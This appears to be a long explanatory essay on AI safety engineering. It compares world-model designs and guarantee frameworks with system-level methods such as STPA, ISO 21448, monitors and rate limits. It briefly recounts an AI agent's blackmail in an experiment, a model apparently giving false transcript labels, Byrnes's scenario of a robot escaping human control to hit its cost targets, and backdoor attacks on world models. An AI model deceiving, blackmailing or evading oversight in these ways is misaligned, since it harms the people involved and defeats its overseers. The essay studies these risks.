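Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a penalty of 1, or a slow route, with a penalty of 3. Hitting someone adds a penalty of 1,000. The slow route has no pedestrians, but the true risk of hitting someone on the fast route is 0.01. The fast route's expected penalty is therefore $1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 11$, so the robot should take the slow one. The table shows how the robot's planner can go wrong.

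| Predicted risk on the fast route | Is hitting someone on the cost list? | Cost of fast route | Cost of slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | Yes | 11 | 3 | Slow |
| 0.001 (too low) | Yes | 2 | 3 | Fast |
| 0.01 (correct) | No | 1 | 3 | Fast |

A better world model would prevent the mistake in the middle row but not the one in the last row, where the robot already predicts the risk correctly and nobody has told it that the risk matters. LeCun's design needs both an accurate model and a complete list of costs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, treats an inaccurate model and a missing safety objective as separate faults, so that a failure caused by one isn't blamed on the other.

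The model doesn't have to be perfect. The robot takes the slow route whenever the predicted risk is above 0.002, so it would still do so if the model predicted 0.005, which is wrong by half. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plan looks safest. An average accuracy score doesn't measure how many errors are decision-critical. The theorems about capable agents don't help much either, because they guarantee little about the probability of rare events.

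A planner also tends to pick plans that its model mistakenly rates as good. Suppose there are 20 fast routes, each with a true risk of 0.01, and the model has a 95% chance of getting each route's risk right but otherwise predicts 0.001. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one dangerous route looks safe. That route's predicted cost is 2, so the planner picks it over the slow route. The robot therefore goes the wrong way on most days. With 99% accuracy, it would still do so on 18% of days.

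Engineers can make a guardrail a constraint, which rules out any plan that violates it, whatever the plan's other advantages. This matters when the safe option carries a high penalty. If roadworks raised the slow route's total penalty to 15, a robot that minimizes the total would take the fast route, at 11, despite a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting someone. A robot forbidden to take any route with a risk above 0.001 would take the slow one. But the constraint applies to the predicted risk, so it would still allow a more dangerous route if the model wrongly predicted a risk of 0.001.

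In LeCun's slides, the system can also plan for the worst case instead of the average. The worst case on the fast route has a cost of 1,001, so the robot would avoid that route however unlikely a collision was. In a real city, though, every route has some chance of a collision, so a robot that planned this way would have no reason to prefer a quiet street to a crowded one.

### What AMI Labs has shown

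LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build this kind of AI at a new company, AMI Labs. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In its statement of aims, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, remember, plan, and "are controllable and safe". A longer version, in Conffab's *AMI Labs Real World Real Intelligence*, says the systems will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails" and mentions industrial process control and wearable devices as uses.

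Most of the public evidence so far is about prediction and planning. Tech Times reported in June that new preprints from LeCun's circle supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models are brittle. In September, AMI Labs' vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans in public, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but its guardrails are still an aim.

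VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun's stronger claim for the design itself, that people can give these systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". That would be an improvement on an agent like Claudius, but it wouldn't help with the vacuum cleaner that earns points for dirt, whose goal is the problem.

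### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

In a 2022 paper, LeCun described part of the cost module as hard-wired, like an animal's innate drives. The cost would rise when the robot's battery ran low, when the robot was at risk of damage, or when a person nearby was in pain. It would fall when people praised the robot or when the robot encountered something new. A separate part, the critic, would learn to predict these costs.

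Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to write in the hard-wired part of LeCun's design. Byrnes is a safety researcher who works on AI designs inspired by the brain, and he accepts that LeCun's design might lead to powerful AI. He objects that several of the suggested drives would work against human control. If a robot is penalized when its battery is low, and its world model predicts that people may not recharge it, the plan with the lowest penalty may be to make sure it never needs their permission. Removing the battery penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any ambitious goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach with more resources and no off switch.

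The friendly drives are supposed to counteract this. LeCun's paper gives them only a few phrases, so Byrnes worked out how someone might build them:

1. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?"
2. A weighted average turns the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
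3. Engineers train a network to predict the score for any frame, then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they thank it deliriously for keeping the drip on. The people are close by, joyful, full of praise and free of pain, so the scene could get the best possible score. He says nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would.

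Both learned parts have to generalize to situations unlike those in their training data. The frozen network has to extend people's ratings to new scenes, and the critic has to extend past costs to new plans. The planner makes this harder because it searches for the plans that score best, including any that score well only because of an error. The same problem arose with the 20 fast routes, but here the errors are in the costs. A more accurate world model would not correct these errors, and might help the planner find more of them.

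One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's summaries, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the module judge new scenes but make correct ratings harder to collect. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating might depend on whether the summary represents the physical well-being or the distress, and people can't easily read the summaries. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its summaries could change while the cost module stays fixed.

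Another reader suggested training other networks to translate the summaries into text, and updating the world model rarely, perhaps at most once every five years, so that people and the cost module could keep up. That might work, but it would lose much of the advantage of a system that learns.

A third reader proposed a network that predicts how a typical person would feel in any situation, but admitted that this didn't seem enough to make the result safe. The idea looks more promising now than it did in 2023, since language models judge ordinary situations about as well as people do. But a planner would still search for cases that the network gets wrong, much as KataGo's attackers did.

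LeCun's defenders could also say that a paper presenting a broad vision needn't settle every detail. But Byrnes compares the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that spends only a few sentences on whether the species will care about people. He argues that researchers should solve that problem before the others.

His objection is strongest against a general agent that can act in the open world. A machine that controls a chemical reactor needs a much shorter list of costs, which engineers can write down as limits on temperature and pressure. Industrial control is one of AMI Labs' intended markets. Byrnes also recognises that designs like LeCun's have an advantage over language models, which mix the world model and the values together. In these designs they are separate data structures, so researchers know where each one is and what it does, even if they can't read either.

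### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which asks for a mathematical proof before a system is put to use. It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the delivery robot, the verifier might have to prove that

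$$P_M(\text{collision} \mid \pi) \le 0.0001$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's rule for choosing actions and $P_M$ is the probability according to the world model $M$.

LeCun's planner scores one plan at a time, but this proof would cover everything the robot might do. Nobody would have to trust the AI, either. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI could write both the robot's controller and the proof, and a small conventional program could check the proof.

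The weak point in the formula is the model, $M$. If $M$ assumes that nobody moves faster than a running adult, and a child on an electric scooter comes round the corner, the robot can hit the child even though the proof is valid. Wang and colleagues note that formal guarantees in general hold only if their assumptions about the state of the world and how it changes are true.

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that the approach is severely limited because a proof is about symbols, and somebody still has to show that the symbols match the world. For many of the threats that people most want to rule out, such as an AI designing a dangerous virus, the model would have to represent human biology in far more detail than anyone can manage, and would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon.

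Supporters reply that the model can be deliberately cautious. It could assume that anyone might come out of any doorway at any plausible speed, and a proof that held under those assumptions would cover the scooter too. The robot would then have to move very slowly past every doorway. Giving up speed for safety makes sense for some machines, but people have to know in advance which quantities to be cautious about, and they can't set a cautious limit on a danger they have left out of the model.

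In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, distinguishes predicting what will probably happen from justifying confidence that a system will remain acceptably safe. A learned world model may capture that collisions are more common in fog. An engineer also needs to know how the risk changes as the fog thickens and the sensors degrade, and when tests done in clear weather no longer apply. Learned models usually don't represent those assumptions and limits explicitly. Guaranteed Safe AI would have people write some of them down, which is an advantage over a learned predictor with a good test score.

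The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency turned these ideas into a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan at its launch in 2024 was to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications, use advanced AI to help write the models and proofs, and test the results in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would let through only those AI solutions that came with a proof. These were sensible places to start. For a power grid, for example, engineers already have good equations, and operators can say fairly precisely what they want to avoid. Nobody has equations that good for an office where an AI agent reads everyone's email, or can say as precisely what the agent should avoid.

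### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has also developed a proposal of his own, called Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to pursue it. Worden describes it as an AI that forms theories about the world from evidence but does not act on the world. It has a world model, which holds many competing theories with a probability for each, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. Another AI could propose an action, and the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm:

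$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) = \sum_i P(T_i \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T_i)$$

where $a$ is the action and each $T_i$ is a theory.

Keeping several theories can change a robot's decision. Suppose the evidence gives a 90% probability to a theory that the fast route has a risk of 0.001, and 10% to a theory that a school lets out at that hour and the risk is 0.05. A robot that used only the more probable theory would calculate an expected loss of 2 for the fast route and take it. Averaging over both theories gives a risk of 0.0059 and an expected loss of 6.9, so the robot takes the slow route. This guards against overconfidence as long as the robot's theories include the one with the higher risk.

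The lack of goals is meant to answer the other side's main objection. Unlike Bensinger's genie, a system with no goals of its own could use what it knows about people only to answer questions. It would also have no reason to give a false answer to avoid the consequences of a true one, which Claude Mythos Preview apparently did when it labelled transcripts.

It is uncertain whether anyone can build such a system and keep it that way. People can still use a program with no goals to pursue their own, as the drug-design program's users did when they asked it for poisons. If someone repeatedly asked a Scientist AI which of a thousand actions would make the most money and carried out each answer, the combination would behave much like an agent. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail also needs a definition of harm. If the definition leaves out a kind of harm, the guardrail can allow an action that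 causes it even when its estimates are perfectly calibrated, as in the last row of the robot's table.

Worden worries instead about Bengio's short-term plans to use neural networks for both the world model and the inference machine. He also doubts that these networks will learn quickly enough. Bengio expects to need only enough data to identify the leading theories, which he thinks will be much less than a network needs to learn the answers directly. Worden notes that children can learn a word from three or four examples, and that neural networks are still many orders of magnitude slower than an ideal learner.

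### Worden's model of the social world

Worden wants engineers to write the world model in conventional software so that they can prove things about it. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking them up in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he argues, the tests show only that it works in those 120 cases. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers have a simple theory of how it works, and the tests support the theory.

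Worden overstates the case against testing. If the program passed all 120 tests, and they were a random sample of what users will ask, its failure rate is probably below about 2.5%. But Worden is right that we can learn little from such a sample about rare failures, or about inputs that an attacker chooses.

Worden argues that a model of physics would miss most of what language-model agents do. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, a physical simulation would have predicted only that a message would travel from one computer to another. To predict the harm, a guardrail would have to represent a marriage, a secret and a threat. He therefore wants world models to include people's beliefs, feelings and relationships.

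Worden would start with what linguists call common ground, the facts that people in a conversation take for granted. When Anna says "He will come" and Ben answers "We'll set off then", Ben's reply makes sense because both know who "he" is and have just added his arrival to their shared facts. Worden argues that language models hallucinate because they have no stable record of this kind and can switch assumptions in the middle of an answer. In his design, a symbolic program between the user and the language model keeps the record. It translates what each of them writes into facts, compares those facts with the kinds of conversation it is certified to support, and blocks anything outside them.

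Worden acknowledges that this would be hard. Nobody has yet written conventional software that can reliably turn unrestricted language into facts. Theories of society also lack the known limits and precise predictions that theories of physics usually have. A guardrail could allow for this by predicting a wide range of possible outcomes, but then it would have to be very cautious. If it blocked every message whose effect on the reader was uncertain, it would block most messages worth sending.

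Worden also suggests an alternative that avoids checking every conversation. An "Engineer AI" would only design devices, such as computer programs, and would supply a theory of how each one works and a proof that it is safe. Conventional software would check the proof before anyone used the device. Worden tried a small version of this on several online AI services, asking for a program to find the area of a circle from three of the points where it crosses the axes, with an explanation of why the program works. Most of the answers were correct, but some programs were wrong and some explanations did not match the program. He thinks such errors are tolerable if a reliable checker rejects bad proofs until the AI produces a good one. The circle problem has an agreed correct answer, but for a program that handles people's money or medical records, someone would first have to define "safe", and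 the proof would again depend on a model of how people behave.

### How learned world models fail

LeCun's world model would be a neural network trained on data, as would Bengio's at first, and such models have their own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues draw on 163 works to trace these weaknesses through six stages: observations, memory, prediction, planning, action and learning from the results. They attribute each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. By that rule, the failure in the Tempe crash began at the memory stage, when Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. The delay before braking was another fault, at the action stage.

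Some failures come from gaps in the training data. A robot may have seen a staircase thousands of times without ever having driven towards it, so its model's prediction of what would happen is a guess. Other failures come from compression. A model trained to predict rewards or the next scene may drop details that rarely affect either, such as a wet patch on the floor. This is a particular concern for a JEPA, which saves time by leaving out detail. Wang and colleagues point out that a feature can be irrelevant to the reward and still matter for safety.

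Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. One study in the survey found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step doesn't necessarily correlate with how well a system using it performs. A model could improve its average accuracy by getting better at predicting empty corridors while staying just as bad at predicting people.

Attackers can also exploit a world model. In an attack called BadDreamer, researchers inserted a rider into the early frames of training videos but not the later ones. A model trained on these videos learned to leave a clearly visible rider out of its predictions, so a planner that relied on it would plan as if the road ahead were empty. Another attack, ARB4WM, made small changes to an agent's input images, which degraded its control in a simulated task. In a third study, researchers placed objects near a parked car so that a self-driving system's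 laser sensor data gave a false history of the car's movement. This changed the system's predictions and plans.

None of these attacks hurt anyone. The parked-car study used real sensor data, but the altered plans caused no actual crashes, and much of the other evidence in the survey comes from simulations. Wang and colleagues found few studies that follow an error from a faulty prediction to its consequences. The survey therefore shows that learned world models can fail in these ways, but not how often they would in practice.

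Safety measures can corrupt a world model that keeps learning. Suppose the delivery robot decides to drive through a crowd, and an emergency system stops it. If the robot's records pair the action it chose with the outcome that followed, they will show that driving through crowds hurts nobody. A model trained on those records would predict a low risk, much as the pneumonia programs did for patients with asthma. Engineers can avoid this by recording the action the robot actually took, or by including the emergency system in the model. But if they include the emergency system and later remove it from the robot, the model's predictions will be wrong when nothing else can stop the robot.

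## Safety methods that do not rely on the system's understanding

An engineer can make a machine safer without improving its world model by changing where it works, what it controls, how fast it can act and who can stop it. These measures suit narrow systems well, because a robot vacuum or an order router can do damage even if it represents almost nothing about the world. To choose between them, safety engineers treat a hazard as a property of the machine, people and surroundings together. For example, an open staircase becomes more dangerous when a robot at the top could fall onto a child at the bottom.

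### How safe parts make an unsafe system

Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought the ferries of coastal Washington State to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. The ferries, cars and anti-theft devices had all worked as their makers intended, so testing each of them alone would have found nothing wrong.

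In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents, however good their parts are. These systems are tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects the others and leaves little time to intervene. Their parts also interact in ways that the operators can't follow. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply the theory to AI and expect more such accidents as AI takes on broader roles, because AI makes the systems around it harder to understand. Knight Capital's router is an example of tight coupling, since nothing stopped its mistaken orders before they reached the stock exchanges.

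Coupling can also defeat a safety measure. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had fans and valves to keep smoke out of the cabin, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move. Suppose the battery had failed once in 10 million hours, as calculated, and the smoke system once in 1,000 uses. If the two failures were independent, smoke would reach the cabin once in 10 billion hours. If a battery failure always disabled the smoke system, smoke would reach the cabin once in 10 million hours, as often as it would without the system.

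Some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident, which seems to contradict Perrow. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two views, which holds that an accident may be inevitable in the long run, but that this hardly matters if the expected wait is longer than the system's working life. The wait gets shorter when a good record makes people complacent and they gradually stop following procedures, which accident researchers call practical drift. Uber's distracted operator in Tempe, for example, had stopped doing the job that the test's safety depended on.

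Extra safety equipment doesn't always help, because it adds parts that can interact. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and left the operators more confused.

### The steps of STPA

Leveson's method, STPA, is a way to find dangerous interactions before they hurt anyone. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that people want to avoid, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then turn each hazard into a constraint. If the hazard is that two aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart.
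2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up.
3. They take each command and ask when it would create a hazard to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too soon or too late. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe control action, and add constraints or change the design to prevent it.

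Analysts using STPA consider world models at the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas call the information a controller uses to make decisions its "process model", and they list a wrong process model as one of four general reasons for an unsafe control action. The others are a breakdown of the controller, a bad decision procedure, and a harmful command from another controller. STPA can therefore include Marcus's diagnosis, but analysts consider it only after they have decided what the machine must not do.

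The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an example in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), shows that a wrong process model can have a simple remedy. The legs shook as they unfolded, their sensors reported a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced false signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. A rule to discard touchdown signals produced while the legs unfolded would probably have saved the lander, without giving the software a better model of Mars.

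Analysts have used STPA on many kinds of machine, including electric air taxis (*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, 2025) and a robot that assists with breast screening (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026). Leveson and Thomas, who are describing their own method, write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also favours STPA, but rates its cost and time as high and those of two older methods as low.

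### A driverless car after a collision

Suppose a driverless car has just hit something and stopped in a traffic lane, as Cruise's taxi did in San Francisco. It can stay there or pull over.

The most important loss to avoid is injury. Blocked roads are another, because a stationary car can hold up an ambulance. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in the way at emergencies. The two hazards are therefore that the car moves while a person is under or against it, and that it stands where other vehicles may hit it or can't get past. The matching constraints are that the car must not move in the first situation and must not stay put in the second. These constraints can conflict, and it is better for people to resolve the conflict during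 design than for software to resolve it in a twentieth of a second.

In the diagram of Cruise's arrangement, remote staff are at the top, the driving software is below them, and the motor and brakes are at the bottom. The staff could intervene only when the software requested help. After the crash, the software sent a request but drove off without waiting for a reply, so the people best able to recognise what had happened had no influence on the decision to drive off. Analysts can often spot this kind of flaw as soon as they have drawn the diagram.

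The table applies the third step to the command to pull over.

| What is wrong with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The car stays on a railway crossing although nobody is near it |
| The software gives it | The car pulls over while a person is under it |
| The timing is wrong | The car moves before anyone has checked the space beneath it |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway across another lane, or keeps going after its wheels meet resistance |

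Leveson and Thomas want each entry to describe the true circumstances, whatever the controller has recorded. The second entry therefore says that a person is under the car. It doesn't say that the software has mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact, because that is only one of the possible causes:

- The software's record of the scene is wrong, as it was in San Francisco.
- The rule is wrong. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, but a cyclist who hits the side of a car can also end up under its wheels, so the rule would be dangerous even if the software identified every impact correctly.
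- A remote worker orders the car to move after watching a video that leaves out something important. The clips that reached Cruise's staff showed the first impact but not the dragging.
- The car's computer restarts after a power fault and has no record of the collision.

One rule deals with much of this: after any impact that may have involved a person, the car must keep its brakes on until a human has confirmed that nobody is under it or against it. Koopman recommends a very similar rule. To follow it, the software has to detect the impact and keep a record of it, but it doesn't have to work out which side of the car was hit, track where the person went or recognize a pair of legs.

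Even with the rule, the remote worker still needs a better view of the underside of the car, and the designers still need an exception for railway crossings or a way to keep cars from stopping on them. The industry calls a safe stop a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, and the remaining risk may not be minimal.

Ordinary STPA treats a neural network as a single black box. Analysts can state what the network must not do without looking inside, which is useful when they can't interpret it. Kou and colleagues object that this hides causes of unsafe behavior such as biased training data. In their extended version, analysts look for unsafe actions during data collection and training as well as on the road.

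### Harm without a fault

The car industry standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a vehicle's intended functions are not good enough, even though nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), ISO 26262 does not deal adequately with the weaknesses of AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

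*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the SOTIF standard distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. In the first, the specification is incomplete or wrong, as Uber's was about where people cross roads. In the second, the specification is adequate but the technology can't meet it, as when a sensor can't detect objects through fog. Either kind may stay hidden until a particular situation, called a triggering condition, exposes it. The two kinds roughly correspond to a wrong rule and a wrong picture of the world, and the standard requires engineers to look for both.

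The standard also sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples below are for an imaginary robotaxi.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Thick fog hides pedestrians from the cameras | Another car throws a pedestrian into the taxi's lane |
| **Harmless** | A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk in daylight | A marching band passes on the pavement |

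Whether a situation is hazardous depends on the vehicle, so fog that is hazardous to one taxi might be harmless to another with better sensors. Engineers address known hazardous situations by changing the design and evaluating the remaining risk. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown hazardous situations is low enough.

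Testing can reduce the number of unknown hazardous situations but can't eliminate them. Suppose there are 100 types of hazardous situation that nobody has thought of, and a car meets each type once every million miles on average. After a million miles of testing, about 37 types will still be unknown, and a car will meet one of them about every 27,000 miles. After three million miles, about five will remain, and a car will meet one about every 200,000 miles. Real situations are not equally common, so the last few to turn up may be far rarer than this. Nobody can tell how many are left. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on test situations, notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous situations exist.

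The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so a similar standard for drug design would not have covered the program that proposed poisons. ISO started drafting a second edition in July 2026.

### Limits on where a system may operate

One measure in ISO 21448 is to restrict what a vehicle does. The manufacturer can define an operational design domain, the set of conditions the vehicle is intended to work in, such as dry roads below 40 mph in one part of a city. Kou and colleagues list driving outside this domain as a separate hazard.

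A limit of this kind prevents failures in conditions the makers already know are difficult. It can be very simple to enforce. Keeping a robotaxi away from school bus routes at certain times requires a map and a clock, and keeping a robot vacuum away from the stairs requires a gate. Limits that depend on the weather are harder to enforce, because a car must detect fog before it can stop driving in it. Under a draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the driver or the car should take over safely or bring the car to a stop when, for example, the car leaves the domain.

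The limits can also change with the state of the vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) sets the limits for remotely driven vehicles by whether they can still bring themselves to a safe stop. It cites a 2018 proposal to tighten a car's limits during a drive, which could help if a sensor fails.

Such limits don't help when a system fails in conditions its makers thought it could handle, as Uber's did on a familiar route in Tempe.

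### Monitors and action filters

A run-time monitor watches a system while it operates and intervenes if the system exceeds a set limit. An action filter checks each command before it takes effect and blocks forbidden ones. Both can be much simpler than the system they supervise. A monitor on a chemical reactor may need only a thermometer, a pressure gauge and a limit for each reading.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) gives a reason for wanting safety methods that don't rely on the system's understanding. Safety-critical systems have to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours, and AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. Demonstrating such a rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for a single car driving nonstop.

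Suppose instead that the driving software gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor stops all but one in 10,000 of those commands. Together they meet the target. Engineers could check the first figure by running the software for 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, and the second by having the monitor stop 30,000 dangerous commands in a row.

The calculation is valid only if the monitor's miss rate holds for the commands the software gets wrong. If the monitor and the software use the same camera, and glare on the lens accounts for half of the software's dangerous commands, the monitor may miss that half too. The pair would then fail about once in 20,000 hours, only about half as often as the software alone. The Volvo in Tempe had an independent braking system with its own radar, but Uber had switched it off.

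Monitors and filters work best against single commands that a few measurements show to be dangerous. A filter that can only block commands doesn't help if the danger lies in doing nothing, such as failing to brake. It will also pass a series of individually harmless steps that together cause harm. A monitor that can take action can itself cause harm by acting when there is no hazard. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) analyses a car approaching a junction where a truck blocks part of the road, and lists as unsafe both failing to swerve when there is a hazard and swerving when there is none.

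A filter can also block the action that would have prevented an accident. Airliners use thrust reversers to slow down after landing. Reversers are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until it registers that the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels slid instead of spinning, so the software did not register a landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, the pilots of a Tupolev had the same problem after a soft touchdown in a crosswind. They increased engine power, expecting the reversers to deploy, but this drove the aircraft forward and it hit a highway embankment.

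### Rate limits, halts and permissions

A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time, and an automatic halt stops it when some total, such as its losses, gets too high. Neither requires anyone to know why the system is misbehaving. If Knight Capital's losses had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $10 million a minute, so a halt after one minute would have prevented nearly all of the damage. The same halt would have worked if a hacker or a neural network's error had caused the losses.

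These limits protect against fast, repeated mistakes. They do little against slow harm, such as a gradual change in what a social media feed shows people, or against a single harmful act, such as one email. The threshold is also hard to set. A low one halts the system on every busy day, which will tempt its owners to raise it, and a high one allows much of the damage to happen before the system halts. Some machines can't halt safely. A trading program can stop sending orders, but a drone that stops its motors will fall on whatever is below it.

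Restricted permissions remove abilities that a system doesn't need. Replit's plan to keep its agents away from customers' live databases is one example. A company could similarly limit who can change the scoring in a drug-design program, though this would not stop a person it trusted by mistake.

Permissions fail when someone sets them up wrongly, as in the security tests where Claude models turned out to be connected to the internet. They also can't prevent harm that uses an ability the job requires. For example, the agent in Anthropic's blackmail experiment needed email access because its job was to oversee email.

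### Has the world model only moved?

Defenders of world models can object that all these methods rely on a world model too, but one that is in the engineers' heads or built into the monitor instead of the machine. The thrust-reverser software had a very simple one, in which a spinning wheel with weight on it meant the plane had landed, and it was wrong on a wet runway. An STPA relies on what the analysts know, so it will miss hazards that none of them has thought of. Koopman says designers' models of the world will always simplify some things and omit others. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise's staff first called the sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", although Koopman thinks a car throwing a pedestrian into the next lane is quite foreseeable.

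The objection gets stronger as a system's surroundings become more varied. Leveson and Thomas say their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this covers only the ways a command can be wrong. Nobody can prove that a list of circumstances is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives a more formal procedure that helps reviewers find gaps in the list of causes, but it still depends on what people can think of. The work also grows quickly. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper that uses STPA to look for triggering conditions, covers only one hazard and still produces a large number of scenarios. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a related criticism of ISO 21448, which assumes that developers can write a complete enough specification before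 a vehicle goes on the road.

Safety engineers can reply that their model has to cover only the hazards. A full model of Lu and colleagues' maze would have almost two million entries, but a rule that keeps a robot out of ten dangerous squares needs only their locations and a reliable way to tell when the robot is next to one. Similarly, the rule for the car after a collision needs a record of the impact and an answer from a human. Koopman accepts that predicting where a pedestrian will land after another car hits her may be impractical, but a car doesn't need that prediction to slow down when a crash is about to happen nearby.

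This reply is convincing when two conditions hold. A few measurements must be enough to identify the hazard, and some cautious action must be safe even if those measurements are wrong. A reactor that can shut down safely meets both conditions, and a car that has just hit someone usually does too. The thrust reversers fail the second condition, because using them in the air and failing to use them on a short runway can both cause a crash. The guard must therefore be accurate, and a better model of the landing would make it safer.

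An office agent often fails the first condition. No simple measurement can detect blackmail in an email, and a filter that could recognise it would need the kind of social model that Worden proposes. Marcus's demand for reliable understanding makes sense for such a filter. A blunter alternative is to require a person to approve every message before the agent sends it. That would probably have caught the blackmail, but only if the person had read each message carefully, and a firm with someone available to do that has less need for the agent.
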